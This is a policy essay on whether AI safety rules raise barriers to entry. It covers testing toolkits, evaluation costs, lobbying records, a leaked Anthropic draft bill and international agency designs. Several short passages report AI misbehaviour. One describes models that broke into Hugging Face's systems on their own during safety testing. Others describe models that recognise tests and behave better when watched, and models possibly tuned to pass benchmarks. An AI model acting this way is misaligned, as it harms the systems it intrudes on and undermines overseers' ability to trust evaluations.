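Project Moonshot tests applications built on language models. A company connects its application, selects a set of tests called a cookbook, and gets scores. It can also have people or programs attack the application to find weaknesses. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* cover four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of private data and malicious prompts. The tests follow IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), which draws on trials at more than 30 companies. The kit is voluntary, so good results do not prove that a company has obeyed any law.

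AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that companies in those trials asked for common standards and a way to recognise competent testers. Singapore has since proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on AI Verify and the Starter Kit, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. If a law later adopted the standard, a test that followed it could count as evidence of compliance.

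AI Verify Foundation has also begun to accredit testing firms through its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. The programme charges no fee, and accreditation lasts 12 months. Having more accredited testers should lower prices for start-ups that need testing. However, applicants must show financial stability, a track record and a commitment to doing business in Singapore, and the newest testing firms will find these requirements hardest to meet.

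### The European Commission's checker and forms

The European Commission's free tools help firms understand the AI Act. In its Compliance Checker, a firm answers questions about its product and learns which duties probably apply. *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025) also announced a searchable version of the Act and a help desk that takes questions online. The checker is still a trial version, and the Czech Telecommunication Office warns that its output is neither legal advice nor the Commission's official position. The office recommends consulting a lawyer before relying on it.

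Of all the tools described here, the Commission's Model Documentation Form comes closest to producing evidence that a regulator accepts, provided the developer fills it in accurately. The form is part of the code of practice, whose chapters on transparency and copyright give developers "a way to demonstrate compliance", according to the European Commission. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that developers may also prove compliance in other ways. This helps newcomers whose methods do not fit the form, but they then have to work out for themselves how to prove compliance.

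### What the tools save and what still costs money

Shared tools save money on writing tests, reading the law and formatting evidence. The start-up in the first section's example faces a licence cost of $5 million and would enter the market if that cost fell below $4 million, ignoring any wait for approval. Suppose free software saves six months' work by five engineers who each cost $300,000 a year, along with $300,000 of legal and clerical work. The start-up saves $1.05 million, which lowers its licence cost to $3.95 million and makes entry just profitable.

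Running the tests costs money even when the software is free. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 to test nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, or roughly $4,400 per model. That paid for one run of each benchmark per model, and a single run can mislead. On one benchmark, performance fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when agents had to succeed consistently over eight. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per run and $76,000 for eight.

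Researchers have cut the computing needed for simple question-and-answer tests by a factor of 100 to 200 while ranking models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the largest cut they have achieved is a factor of about 3.5. The tests that need little computing are therefore mostly the ones that provide the least information about what a model could do on its own.

These costs would not stop a developer that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, at about $80 million. Eight rounds of both exercises would add $112,000, or 0.14 percent. The costs are a bigger obstacle for the academics and journalists who might check that developer's claims.

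Tests of dangerous abilities can cost much more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that clients wanted a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

A firm also needs people who can design and interpret tests. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of three research programmes in 2026. A start-up would not need to match METR's research, but one such programme would cost as much as the entire licence in the example. Experienced staff can also reduce computing costs. On one web-browsing benchmark, an agent completed 40 percent of tasks for $1,577, while another completed 42 percent for $171.

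Security is a further expense. The institute's playbook explains how to isolate untrusted code and record calls to models, but a firm must still run and protect the machines. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, other attackers probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it raised its security spending. A start-up testing its own unreleased model would have more to lose.

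Outside auditors may become more expensive as demand grows. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Shared software could shorten each audit. Hugging Face complains that developers, academics and auditors repeatedly pay for the same tests because most publish only a final score. If a start-up supplied complete logs in a common format, an auditor could rerun a sample of the tests instead of repeating them all.

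### Tests that models have already seen

Developers can train a model on a published test, deliberately or by accident, and its score is then weak evidence of what it can do with new problems. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that scores of 95 percent across the board could be a sign of such training. Researchers who examined 17 agent benchmarks found that seven held back no questions for later checks and five others held back the wrong kind.

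A public body could publish its testing software and some practice questions while keeping the real questions secret. If a model scored 95 percent on the practice set and 70 percent on equally difficult secret questions, the gap would suggest that the model had been tuned to the practice set. Newcomers could still prepare, because they would know the format and the skills required. But the public body would have to run the test on its own machines or under strict controls, since a developer that hosts the model could record the questions.

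Central testing would also spread the cost of expensive test material. If 15 developers each bought ten software flaws at $75,000 each, they would spend more than $11 million in total. A public body could buy one set for $750,000 and use it to test all their models. However, the public body would have to keep the flaws secret from the software's makers, which would leave its users exposed until the test ended.

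Complete secrecy would make bad tests harder to spot. An agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks in the original version of one airline customer-service benchmark. Outsiders could find this error because the test was public. A public body could make such errors easier to find by publishing old questions once it replaced them.

Secret questions do not help if a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly recognise tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers may have trained their models to do well on the available tests.

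### Passing a test is not the same as being safe

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems on their own during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It is starting to offer this service and would gain if it were required, but the incident supports its case for testing earlier.

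Embedded evaluators would cost a newcomer far more than free software. An authority could limit the expense by using public tests only to decide who needs closer examination. A developer whose models showed little dangerous ability would need no further checks, while one whose models came close to dangerous levels would have to admit evaluators during training. This would work only if the tests detected danger early enough. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. The authority would therefore need a wide margin for error, which means some harmless newcomers would face the full examination.

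### Who controls the standard tests

Leading developers can influence the tests that everyone else must pass, because they can afford the most thorough experiments and decide which outsiders see their unreleased models. Chan told Axios that evaluators have to stay on the companies' "good side" because access is voluntary. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's review of part of the August 2026 report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but a tester that depends on such permission has a reason to be tactful.

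A rule that applies equally to all developers can still favour incumbents. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, the EU's code excuses a developer from outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. An incumbent can compare a new model with its own previous one, but a newcomer has no previous model and may not know enough about a competitor's. The code also excuses developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator, which should help newcomers more while evaluators are scarce.

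Open software gives small firms some protection, because they can inspect a test and object if it suits only one company's products. Few will have the staff to do this, so a public body should make the final choice of tests and disclose who wrote and paid for them. It could also pay for the computing. Repeating both agent exercises eight times for 50 models would cost about $5.6 million, a small part of the $100 million a year that the June draft of the federal bill authorised for CAISI. A public computing cluster like the one California has planned but not funded could run the tests for start-ups and serve academics who check the leading developers' results.

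## Whether leading AI firms have backed safety rules to block rivals

In the AI version of the bootleggers-and-Baptists argument, leading developers are the bootleggers and people who fear AI disasters are the Baptists. The argument predicts that leading firms will support rules that cost their rivals more than themselves and oppose rules that bind mainly themselves. Such opposition is weak evidence for the argument, because almost any firm will resist a rule that costs it money and brings it no benefit. The best test is therefore what leading firms did when they asked for regulation.

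### The licences that OpenAI and Microsoft asked for

On 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an authority to license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke licences. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reports that the agency could be American or global. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports a vaguer version, in which the government would consider a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold. Registration, unlike licensing, would not require developers to get approval.

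Altman also told the senators that new rules should not slow down small companies, researchers and open-source projects. He said oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft (GeekWire, 2023). A week later, OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that developers working below a significant capability threshold should not need licences or audits.

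This exemption counts against the simplest version of the charge. A start-up with a modest model would have needed no licence, while OpenAI would have needed one for its next big model. But a start-up would have needed a licence once it could compete with OpenAI's best model, and would have had to wait for the licence without income from an earlier model.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a similar proposal later that month, calling for licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. He compared the scheme to a driving test, saying "We have to prove that we can drive before we get a license." Microsoft already owned some of the world's largest data centres, so the data-centre licence could have protected its cloud business from new competitors.

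Yandle applied his theory to these proposals in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. He cast Altman as both Baptist and potential bootlegger, but granted that the appeal for regulation might be altruistic. In his view, a leading firm gains most from having a say in the standards that everyone else must meet. He also worried that firms in regulatory sandboxes might learn, under official supervision, what their competitors are developing. Start-ups would be especially at risk because their ideas may be all they have, though a regulator can avoid this by supervising each firm separately.

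Not every large firm wanted licences. IBM's Christina Montgomery, a witness at the same hearing (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*), asked Congress to regulate uses of AI instead, and IBM came out against licensing later that year. IBM sold AI to businesses but was not among the leaders in large general-purpose models, so it had little to gain from barriers to entry in that market. Each company's position suited its own business, as the theory predicts, but each also had plausible public reasons.

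### The case against licences

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the free AI course fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licences would concentrate power dangerously. A company that holds a full model can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build a better one, while customers can use the model only through a restricted service. This widens the company's lead, and under a licensing rule any challenger would need permission before trying to catch up. Howard thought the licensing board would become an obvious target for capture because it would have the final say over who may build the technology.

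Howard also doubted that licences would work, because outsiders can steal a model's weights and volunteers can pool their computers to train a model without a data centre. He estimated the cost of a leading model at about $100 million, which even the smallest of the world's 2,000 largest listed companies could afford. These are good reasons not to rely on a licence alone, but the cost estimate is hard to reconcile with the fear of a permanent monopoly. If thousands of companies can pay for a leading model, the fee and paperwork for a licence will not stop them, although being refused one could.

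He proposed regulating how people use AI instead, arguing that a model nobody uses cannot cause harm. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against that view, because OpenAI's models did damage during safety testing, before any customer had used them. A rule on use would have come too late.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar conclusion in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They compared licensing to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and argued that licensing "only benefits incumbents". They also thought it could make AI less safe, because thousands of products would depend on a few companies' models and could all inherit the same flaw.

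In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler draws on his time as chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The agency oversees more than three million radio-frequency licences. He recalls that broadcasters' licences originally came with duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. The industry gradually got those duties weakened or removed but kept the right to exclude others. Unlicensed "pirate" stations broadcast anyway, and he expects free open models to make pirate AI just as easy.

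The FCC's need to limit the number of licences weakens the comparison. It has to do so because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering. An AI authority would not need such a limit and could approve every developer that passed its tests. Drug licensing, which sets no limit on the number of drug makers, is closer to most AI proposals. Wheeler's warning about duties that fade while privileges remain still applies to drug licensing.

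Wheeler also objects that Altman's licence would cover only the largest developers. He would prefer a new agency to enforce binding standards for everyone who offers AI. That would be fairer in one sense, but it would also put duties on thousands of small firms that Altman's plan would exempt, so an opponent's alternative to licences is not necessarily better for entrants.

### The lobbying record

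Altman's support for licences did not last. When he next testified, in May 2025, he said ill-considered regulation must not slow down American AI, Fortune (2025) reports. The Washington Post reported that he now called a requirement for government approval before release "disastrous". OpenAI had far stronger competitors by then than in 2023, so if it wanted to hold back rivals, it had more reason to call for licensing. But licensing would also have delayed OpenAI's own releases while competitors in China continued theirs, and the hearing was about competition with China.

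The table shows what the main companies and investors did about specific laws. "The freeze" is a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. A dash means the group had no prominent position or spending.

| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal rules | Campaign money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for changes, later signed the code of practice | Opposed | Asked for changes | Supported the final version | Proposed its own framework | None from the company, but its president funds Leading the Future |
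| Anthropic | Signed the code | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Supported | Criticised an early version, supported the final one | Opposed the freeze, wrote its own draft bill | $20 million to Public First Action |
| Google | Asked for changes, later signed the code | Opposed | Trade groups opposed | Trade groups opposed | Lobbied for the freeze | – |
| Meta | Asked for changes, refused to sign the code | Opposed | Trade groups opposed, but Meta welcomed the final law | Trade groups opposed | Lobbied for the freeze | About $65 million |
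| Andreessen Horowitz | – | Opposed | Objected to its approach | Opposed | Supported the freeze | A main funder of Leading the Future |
| Start-up groups | Asked for lighter duties and a delay | Opposed | – | Opposed | – | – |

Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges, wants a single national standard for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Public First Action supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta's money went to candidates for state office, who could pass or block laws like California's.

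SB 1047 is the clearest test, because its training-cost threshold would have placed most of its duties on the leading developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. The second prediction therefore holds, although a firm that wasn't considering its rivals would also have opposed the bill.

The evidence fits the first prediction much less well. If safety rules were a way to keep out start-ups, the largest firms and start-up investors should have taken opposite sides. Instead, the investor Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047 alongside Google and Meta, and about 140 start-ups backed by Y Combinator, another investor, signed a letter against it. In Europe, the French start-up Mistral lobbied in late 2023 against binding duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI and Google also wanted those duties kept light. Both groups may have expected to lose more from the rules than they would gain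 from the harm to competitors. Many start-ups also build on large firms' models and could suffer if those models became more expensive or harder to get.

OpenAI's conduct in Europe is hard to reconcile with its testimony in Washington. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Treating general-purpose models as high-risk would have imposed costs on every developer of such models and hurt small ones most, so a firm looking for a barrier to entry could have welcomed the idea.

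Anthropic is the exception in the table, so it is the main target of accusations of regulatory capture. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with revenue below 500 million dollars from its main duties.

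The reply about customers is only partly convincing, because Anthropic could gain from having more start-ups that buy access to Claude and fewer that train competing models. The exemption is better evidence, since a company that wanted to keep small developers out would be unlikely to endorse a law that leaves them almost free of duties. Anthropic also criticised an early version of the RAISE Act partly because its fines could hurt smaller companies.

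SB 53 could still have given Anthropic an advantage over less prepared rivals, because Anthropic already had a safety framework. But if compliance costs such a rival in the upper tier 5 million dollars a year, as in the earlier example, that is at most 1 percent of its revenue, too little to drive it out of the market.

### OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026

OpenAI again called for federal regulation on 2 June 2026 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint for a national framework. It asks Congress to adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state rules on the same risks. Large developers would have to hire outside auditors every year, and the Commerce Department's CAISI would have to evaluate powerful models before release. The proposal is closer to a licence than anything OpenAI had supported in 2025, but CAISI could not block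 a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation was not finished by the deadline.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision. OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups and says the framework should not lock "today's industry structure into law". Khan responds that the company asserts this protection without designing it. The blueprint does not set the threshold or decide who pays, so the audit and the evaluation could impose a cost on start-ups just as they reach the frontier.

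The blueprint would, however, limit delays for entrants. Suppose ten developers applied at once and CAISI could evaluate only five models within its 60-day deadline. The other five developers could still release their models on day 61, whereas under a licence they would have to wait for the next round. Half of the models could then be released without a finished evaluation, which would benefit leading developers as much as newcomers. This arrangement makes little sense as a way to shut out rivals, but it would suit a firm that wanted government testing without the risk of a refusal.

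OpenAI would gain most from two other parts of the blueprint, which describes in detail how federal law would replace state law but leaves terms such as "severe risk" undefined and asks CAISI to develop ways of measuring some dangers later. Khan warns that Congress could override working state laws years before the federal system was ready. During that gap, the firms in the states' upper tier would have fewer duties, while small developers would gain almost nothing because they have hardly any duties under state law.

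CAISI would also develop its methods with the companies it measures. This is the opportunity that worried Yandle, since a test designed around today's leading models could be a poor fit for a newcomer whose models work differently. Khan argues that the government could hire the experts and get the access needed to run evaluations itself, and that with only about five leading developers, this might be faster than building a private industry of assessors.

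### Anthropic's leaked draft

Anthropic published its own framework eight days after OpenAI's. Khan describes it as modelled on aviation safety, with the government able to block or reverse the release of models that failed their tests. That would have been much stricter than OpenAI's plan. But in October, Politico obtained a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress that gave the government far less power than the framework had suggested.

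The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

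Sacks wrote on 17 October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. The draft classes a model as frontier if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws.

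He has a point about the 10^25 threshold. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run of that size, which cost about $8 million in 2024, will cost $2 million in 2028. DeepSeek's V3 used about a third of that compute, so a start-up that trained a somewhat larger model would cross the threshold. The harm would depend on the duties that followed and on any exemption for firms with little revenue or spending. The EU uses the same threshold without such an exemption.

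Safety advocates attacked the draft for demanding too little. Hashim points out that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas verifiers under the FRONTIER Act need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The court would give no special weight to the views of the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that blocking a model could do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

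Hashim adds that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe, so tightening the rules would take another act of Congress. Hashim does think the draft handles company security, escaped models and the automation of AI research better than the FRONTIER Act.

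The two complaints can both be true, because a law can cover many firms and require little of each. The table compares how the disputed provisions would affect Anthropic and a small developer.

| Provision | Small developer | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 operations | More likely to have duties each year | No difference, since it trains far larger models |
| Evaluators who certify themselves | Cheaper compliance | Cheaper compliance and weaker scrutiny |
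| Court approval before blocking a model | Protection from a hasty order, if it can afford the lawyers | Protection from a hasty order |
| Override of state frontier laws | Little relief, since it has few state duties | Relief from duties in three states |

Only the threshold clearly looks like an attempt to burden rivals. The provision on evaluators would undercut that aim, because a firm that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would make auditors scarce and expensive. Most of the draft is easier to explain as protection for Anthropic against the government. Hashim notes that the executive branch had already targeted the company. He also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether the government can enforce rules against everyone.

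### How Anthropic replied

An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, then gave a longer answer, much of which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's framework as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company would like to become law.

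He promised to rewrite the part on state laws to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He defended the court procedure as a guard against abuse and compared it to emergency powers over workplace and chemical dangers. But he agreed that the burden of proof must not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He said the figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

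Mowshowitz objects that in a workplace emergency the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, so the comparison supports a faster procedure than Anthropic's. He thinks the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. He writes that the government had already done this informally with Anthropic's Fable 5, and that a proper legal procedure would be better for everyone. He takes the risk of abuse seriously but thinks Anthropic put its business interests first.

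On 7 December, Amodei admitted mistakes, saying that he had not read the legislative text himself and that his staff had gone beyond their task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026). A week earlier, he had again asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on all frontier developers. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), Terry describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

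### Which explanation fits

In general, a wish to avoid strict rules explains the industry's behaviour better than a wish to block rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed obligations on themselves in Sacramento and Brussels. Google and Meta lobbied to suspend state laws, and OpenAI and Anthropic wrote federal plans that would override some of them. The calls for licences in 2023 are the best evidence that firms wanted to block rivals, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft fought for a specific licensing bill nearly as hard as OpenAI fought against SB 1047.

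A company can also pursue both aims at once. If Congress seems likely to pass a law, the best outcome for a leading firm may be one that it can easily obey, that overrides tougher state laws, and that takes a newcomer a year to prepare for. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's draft could both have that effect, whatever the companies intended.

Interviews with experts suggest the same. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like in the United States. The experts worried mainly that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily, and less that licensing would protect leading companies from rivals.

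When asked how companies exert influence, 15 of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering which issues policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned academic capture, in which researchers come to depend on companies' money or computing power. Nine mentioned companies' control over information that officials need. The table of positions above covers only advocacy, so it leaves out the channel the experts named most often. The study shows what 17 informed people believed, but it cannot measure how far any of these channels changed a law.

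Wei and his colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research and stronger ethics rules. These would help against both kinds of capture. An agency with its own testers can reject an evaluation method that suits only the leading firms and notice when a leading firm's safety report leaves something out.

Sincere concern is harder to test, because an insincere firm would say the same things. Actions are better evidence if they cost the firm money or came before it had anything to gain. Altman called for government regulation of superhuman machine intelligence in a March 2015 blog post, nine months before he helped to found OpenAI, so he did not invent the idea to protect ChatGPT. Anthropic opposed the freeze on state laws even though the company would have benefited from the freeze. Its support for SB 53 is weaker evidence, since the law mostly required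 what the company already did.

But sincere people can still write self-serving rules. Anthropic's staff know the company's dealings with the government in detail, so they may easily imagine an official abusing the power to block a model. They have less reason to think about how a 20-person start-up would cope with the paperwork. Amodei also said he had not read the draft, and the company's policy staff may want something different from its founder.

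### What a motive can and cannot show

A leading firm's support for a rule should change one's view of it only a little. Suppose that half of all proposed AI safety rules would seriously hurt entrants, and that leading firms back 60 percent of those and 40 percent of the rest. Of every 100 proposals, they would back 30 that would seriously hurt entrants and 20 that would not. Learning of their support would therefore raise the probability that a proposal would seriously hurt entrants from 50 to 60 percent. A legislator would probably learn far more by spending a few hours reading the text to see which firms fall above the threshold and who pays for the tests.

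Motives are more useful for deciding which clauses to read first. A leading developer has an obvious interest in the threshold, the choice of tests and whether the rules override state laws, and it is unlikely to have looked for errors that favour it. Its opponents need the same scrutiny because Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks both invest in start-ups, although Sacks's calculation about 10^25 operations is correct.

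The effect of that threshold on competition depends on the draft's rules for evaluators, which he did not attack. Suppose a start-up spends $8 million on a training run that just crosses the threshold. If competition among self-certified evaluators lowered the price of an evaluation to $100,000, the law would add about 1 percent to the cost of the run, and few start-ups would give up because of it. If Congress instead required licensed evaluators, as safety advocates want, and those evaluators charged $2 million, the law would add 25 percent. Congress could then protect entrants by raising the threshold or paying for the first evaluation, a choice it would face even if everyone who drafted the bill had acted in good faith.

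## Tiers and entrant protections in an international AI agency

A national licence cannot stop a developer from training a dangerous model in another country, so AI companies, academics and campaigners have proposed international agencies. No such agency exists yet, but treaties on nuclear material and chemical weapons have long given small users lighter duties. They show how well such exemptions work when governments have to agree on every change.

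### Licensing firms or certifying states

An international agency could license developers directly. It would examine a developer or its model and grant a licence valid in every member state, much as the EU does for medicines. It could instead certify states and leave each one to license the developers on its territory.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) develops the second design. Its proposed International AI Organization would certify states that had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. Participating states would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could also stop exporting AI chips to them. A state might have to apply these bans to keep its own certificate. Members would then punish violations by default, without having to find the political will each time.

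Civil aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits governments' oversight of airlines. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the UN agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

Certifying states would also help keep trade secrets at home, because national regulators would inspect firms. Trager and colleagues warn that states with weaker AI industries might use international inspections to learn from the leaders, as some are thought to have done with nuclear technology.

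The drawback for entrants is that they may need several licences. If three large markets each required a $5 million licence, a start-up would pay $15 million to sell in all of them, whereas an agency that licensed firms directly would charge that fee once.

### Where the five safeguards would sit

The choice of design determines who writes each safeguard and who can weaken it.

| Safeguard | Agency licenses firms | Agency certifies states |
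|---|---|---|
| Tiered obligations | In the treaty or its technical annex; a state with a veto could block a lighter tier | In national law; any legislature could narrow the lighter tier |
| Fee waivers | In the agency's price list; its largest funders could object | In each regulator's price list; a government short of money could end them |
| Sunset clause | In the treaty; a state with a veto could prevent renewal | In national law; a state whose licensing law lapsed could lose its certificate |
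| Open compliance tooling | One public set of tests; the firms whose experts write it could tilt it | Shared tests plus national extras; regulators could reject each other's results |
| Threshold review | By the agency's staff; member states could overrule them | By the agency for the minimum, then by each state; a slow legislature could leave the old threshold in force |

Certification would not protect entrants from excessive regulation, because the agency would check only that each state met a minimum standard. A government that wanted to protect a national champion could charge small developers the full fee, make them wait a year for a license and still keep its certificate.

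The agency could make some protections a condition of certification, such as a deadline for decisions or a maximum fee for small firms. The international testing scheme for electrical goods already forbids countries to repeat each other's tests, partly to stop them from making the process more burdensome. A similar rule for AI would spare the start-up in the example some of the cost of its second and third licences.

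### Nuclear exemptions that nobody could check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Since the 1970s it has offered a "small quantities protocol" to states that have little or no nuclear material and none in a facility such as a reactor. The protocol suspends most of the detailed rules on reporting and inspection. The IAEA says this is meant to reduce the burden on these states while keeping the system intact.

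Under the original text, the IAEA depended on states to admit when they no longer qualified for the exemption. A state lost the exemption if its holdings exceeded a limit, but it didn't have to report small holdings, and the IAEA had no right to inspect. An exempt state also didn't have to hand over the design of a new facility when it decided to build one. It only had to give six months' notice before bringing in nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group.

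In 2005, the IAEA had these protocols in force with 76 states. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, proposed that the agency either stop granting the exemption and ask states to give it up, or rewrite the text. Its board chose to rewrite it. As IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) explains, the new version is not available to a state that has a nuclear facility or plans to build one. States with very little nuclear material that still qualify must report all of it at the outset and allow inspections, but many of their other duties remain suspended.

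The board could require the new text in future protocols, but each state with an existing protocol had to agree to the change. By June 2025, 86 states had the new version and 13 still had the old one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency no longer draws conclusions about whether those 13 are meeting their obligations.

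Saudi Arabia also had the old text until the end of 2024. It was close to finishing a small research reactor in Riyadh and hoped to enrich uranium eventually. Its crown prince had said for years that the kingdom would develop nuclear weapons if Iran did, VOA reports. The new text would have ended the exemption once Saudi Arabia decided to build the reactor, while the old text let it continue until nuclear material went into the reactor.

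The IAEA negotiated with the Saudi government for years. The energy minister announced in 2023 that the kingdom would give up the protocol, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*. The government made its formal request in July 2024, and IAEA's *An agreement by Exchange of Letters with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2024) records that the exemption ended on 31 December. The board had called for the change 19 years earlier.

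An AI agency could give a similar exemption to states without large data centres. It should end the exemption when a state decides to build one, because the first big training run could finish within months of the data centre's completion. It should also require a short yearly report from every exempt state and keep the right to check it. The report would place almost no burden on the state's start-ups, and without it the agency would have to trust every state that claimed to qualify.

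### Chemical plants: one threshold to declare, another to inspect

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies lighter duties to plants instead of states. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate industry uses them. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is now an ingredient of plastics. The text published by OPCW, the organisation that enforces the convention, sets these yearly thresholds for a single site:

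| Chemicals | Declare above | Open to inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, most dangerous | 1 kilogram | 10 kilograms |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | 100 kilograms | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A new company that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene a year has nothing to declare. If it plans to make 150 tonnes, it must declare the site, its owner, the purpose of production and a rough range for the amount. In Britain, the company sends this forecast to the government (UK government, 2025). Inspectors may visit a site that makes 250 tonnes.

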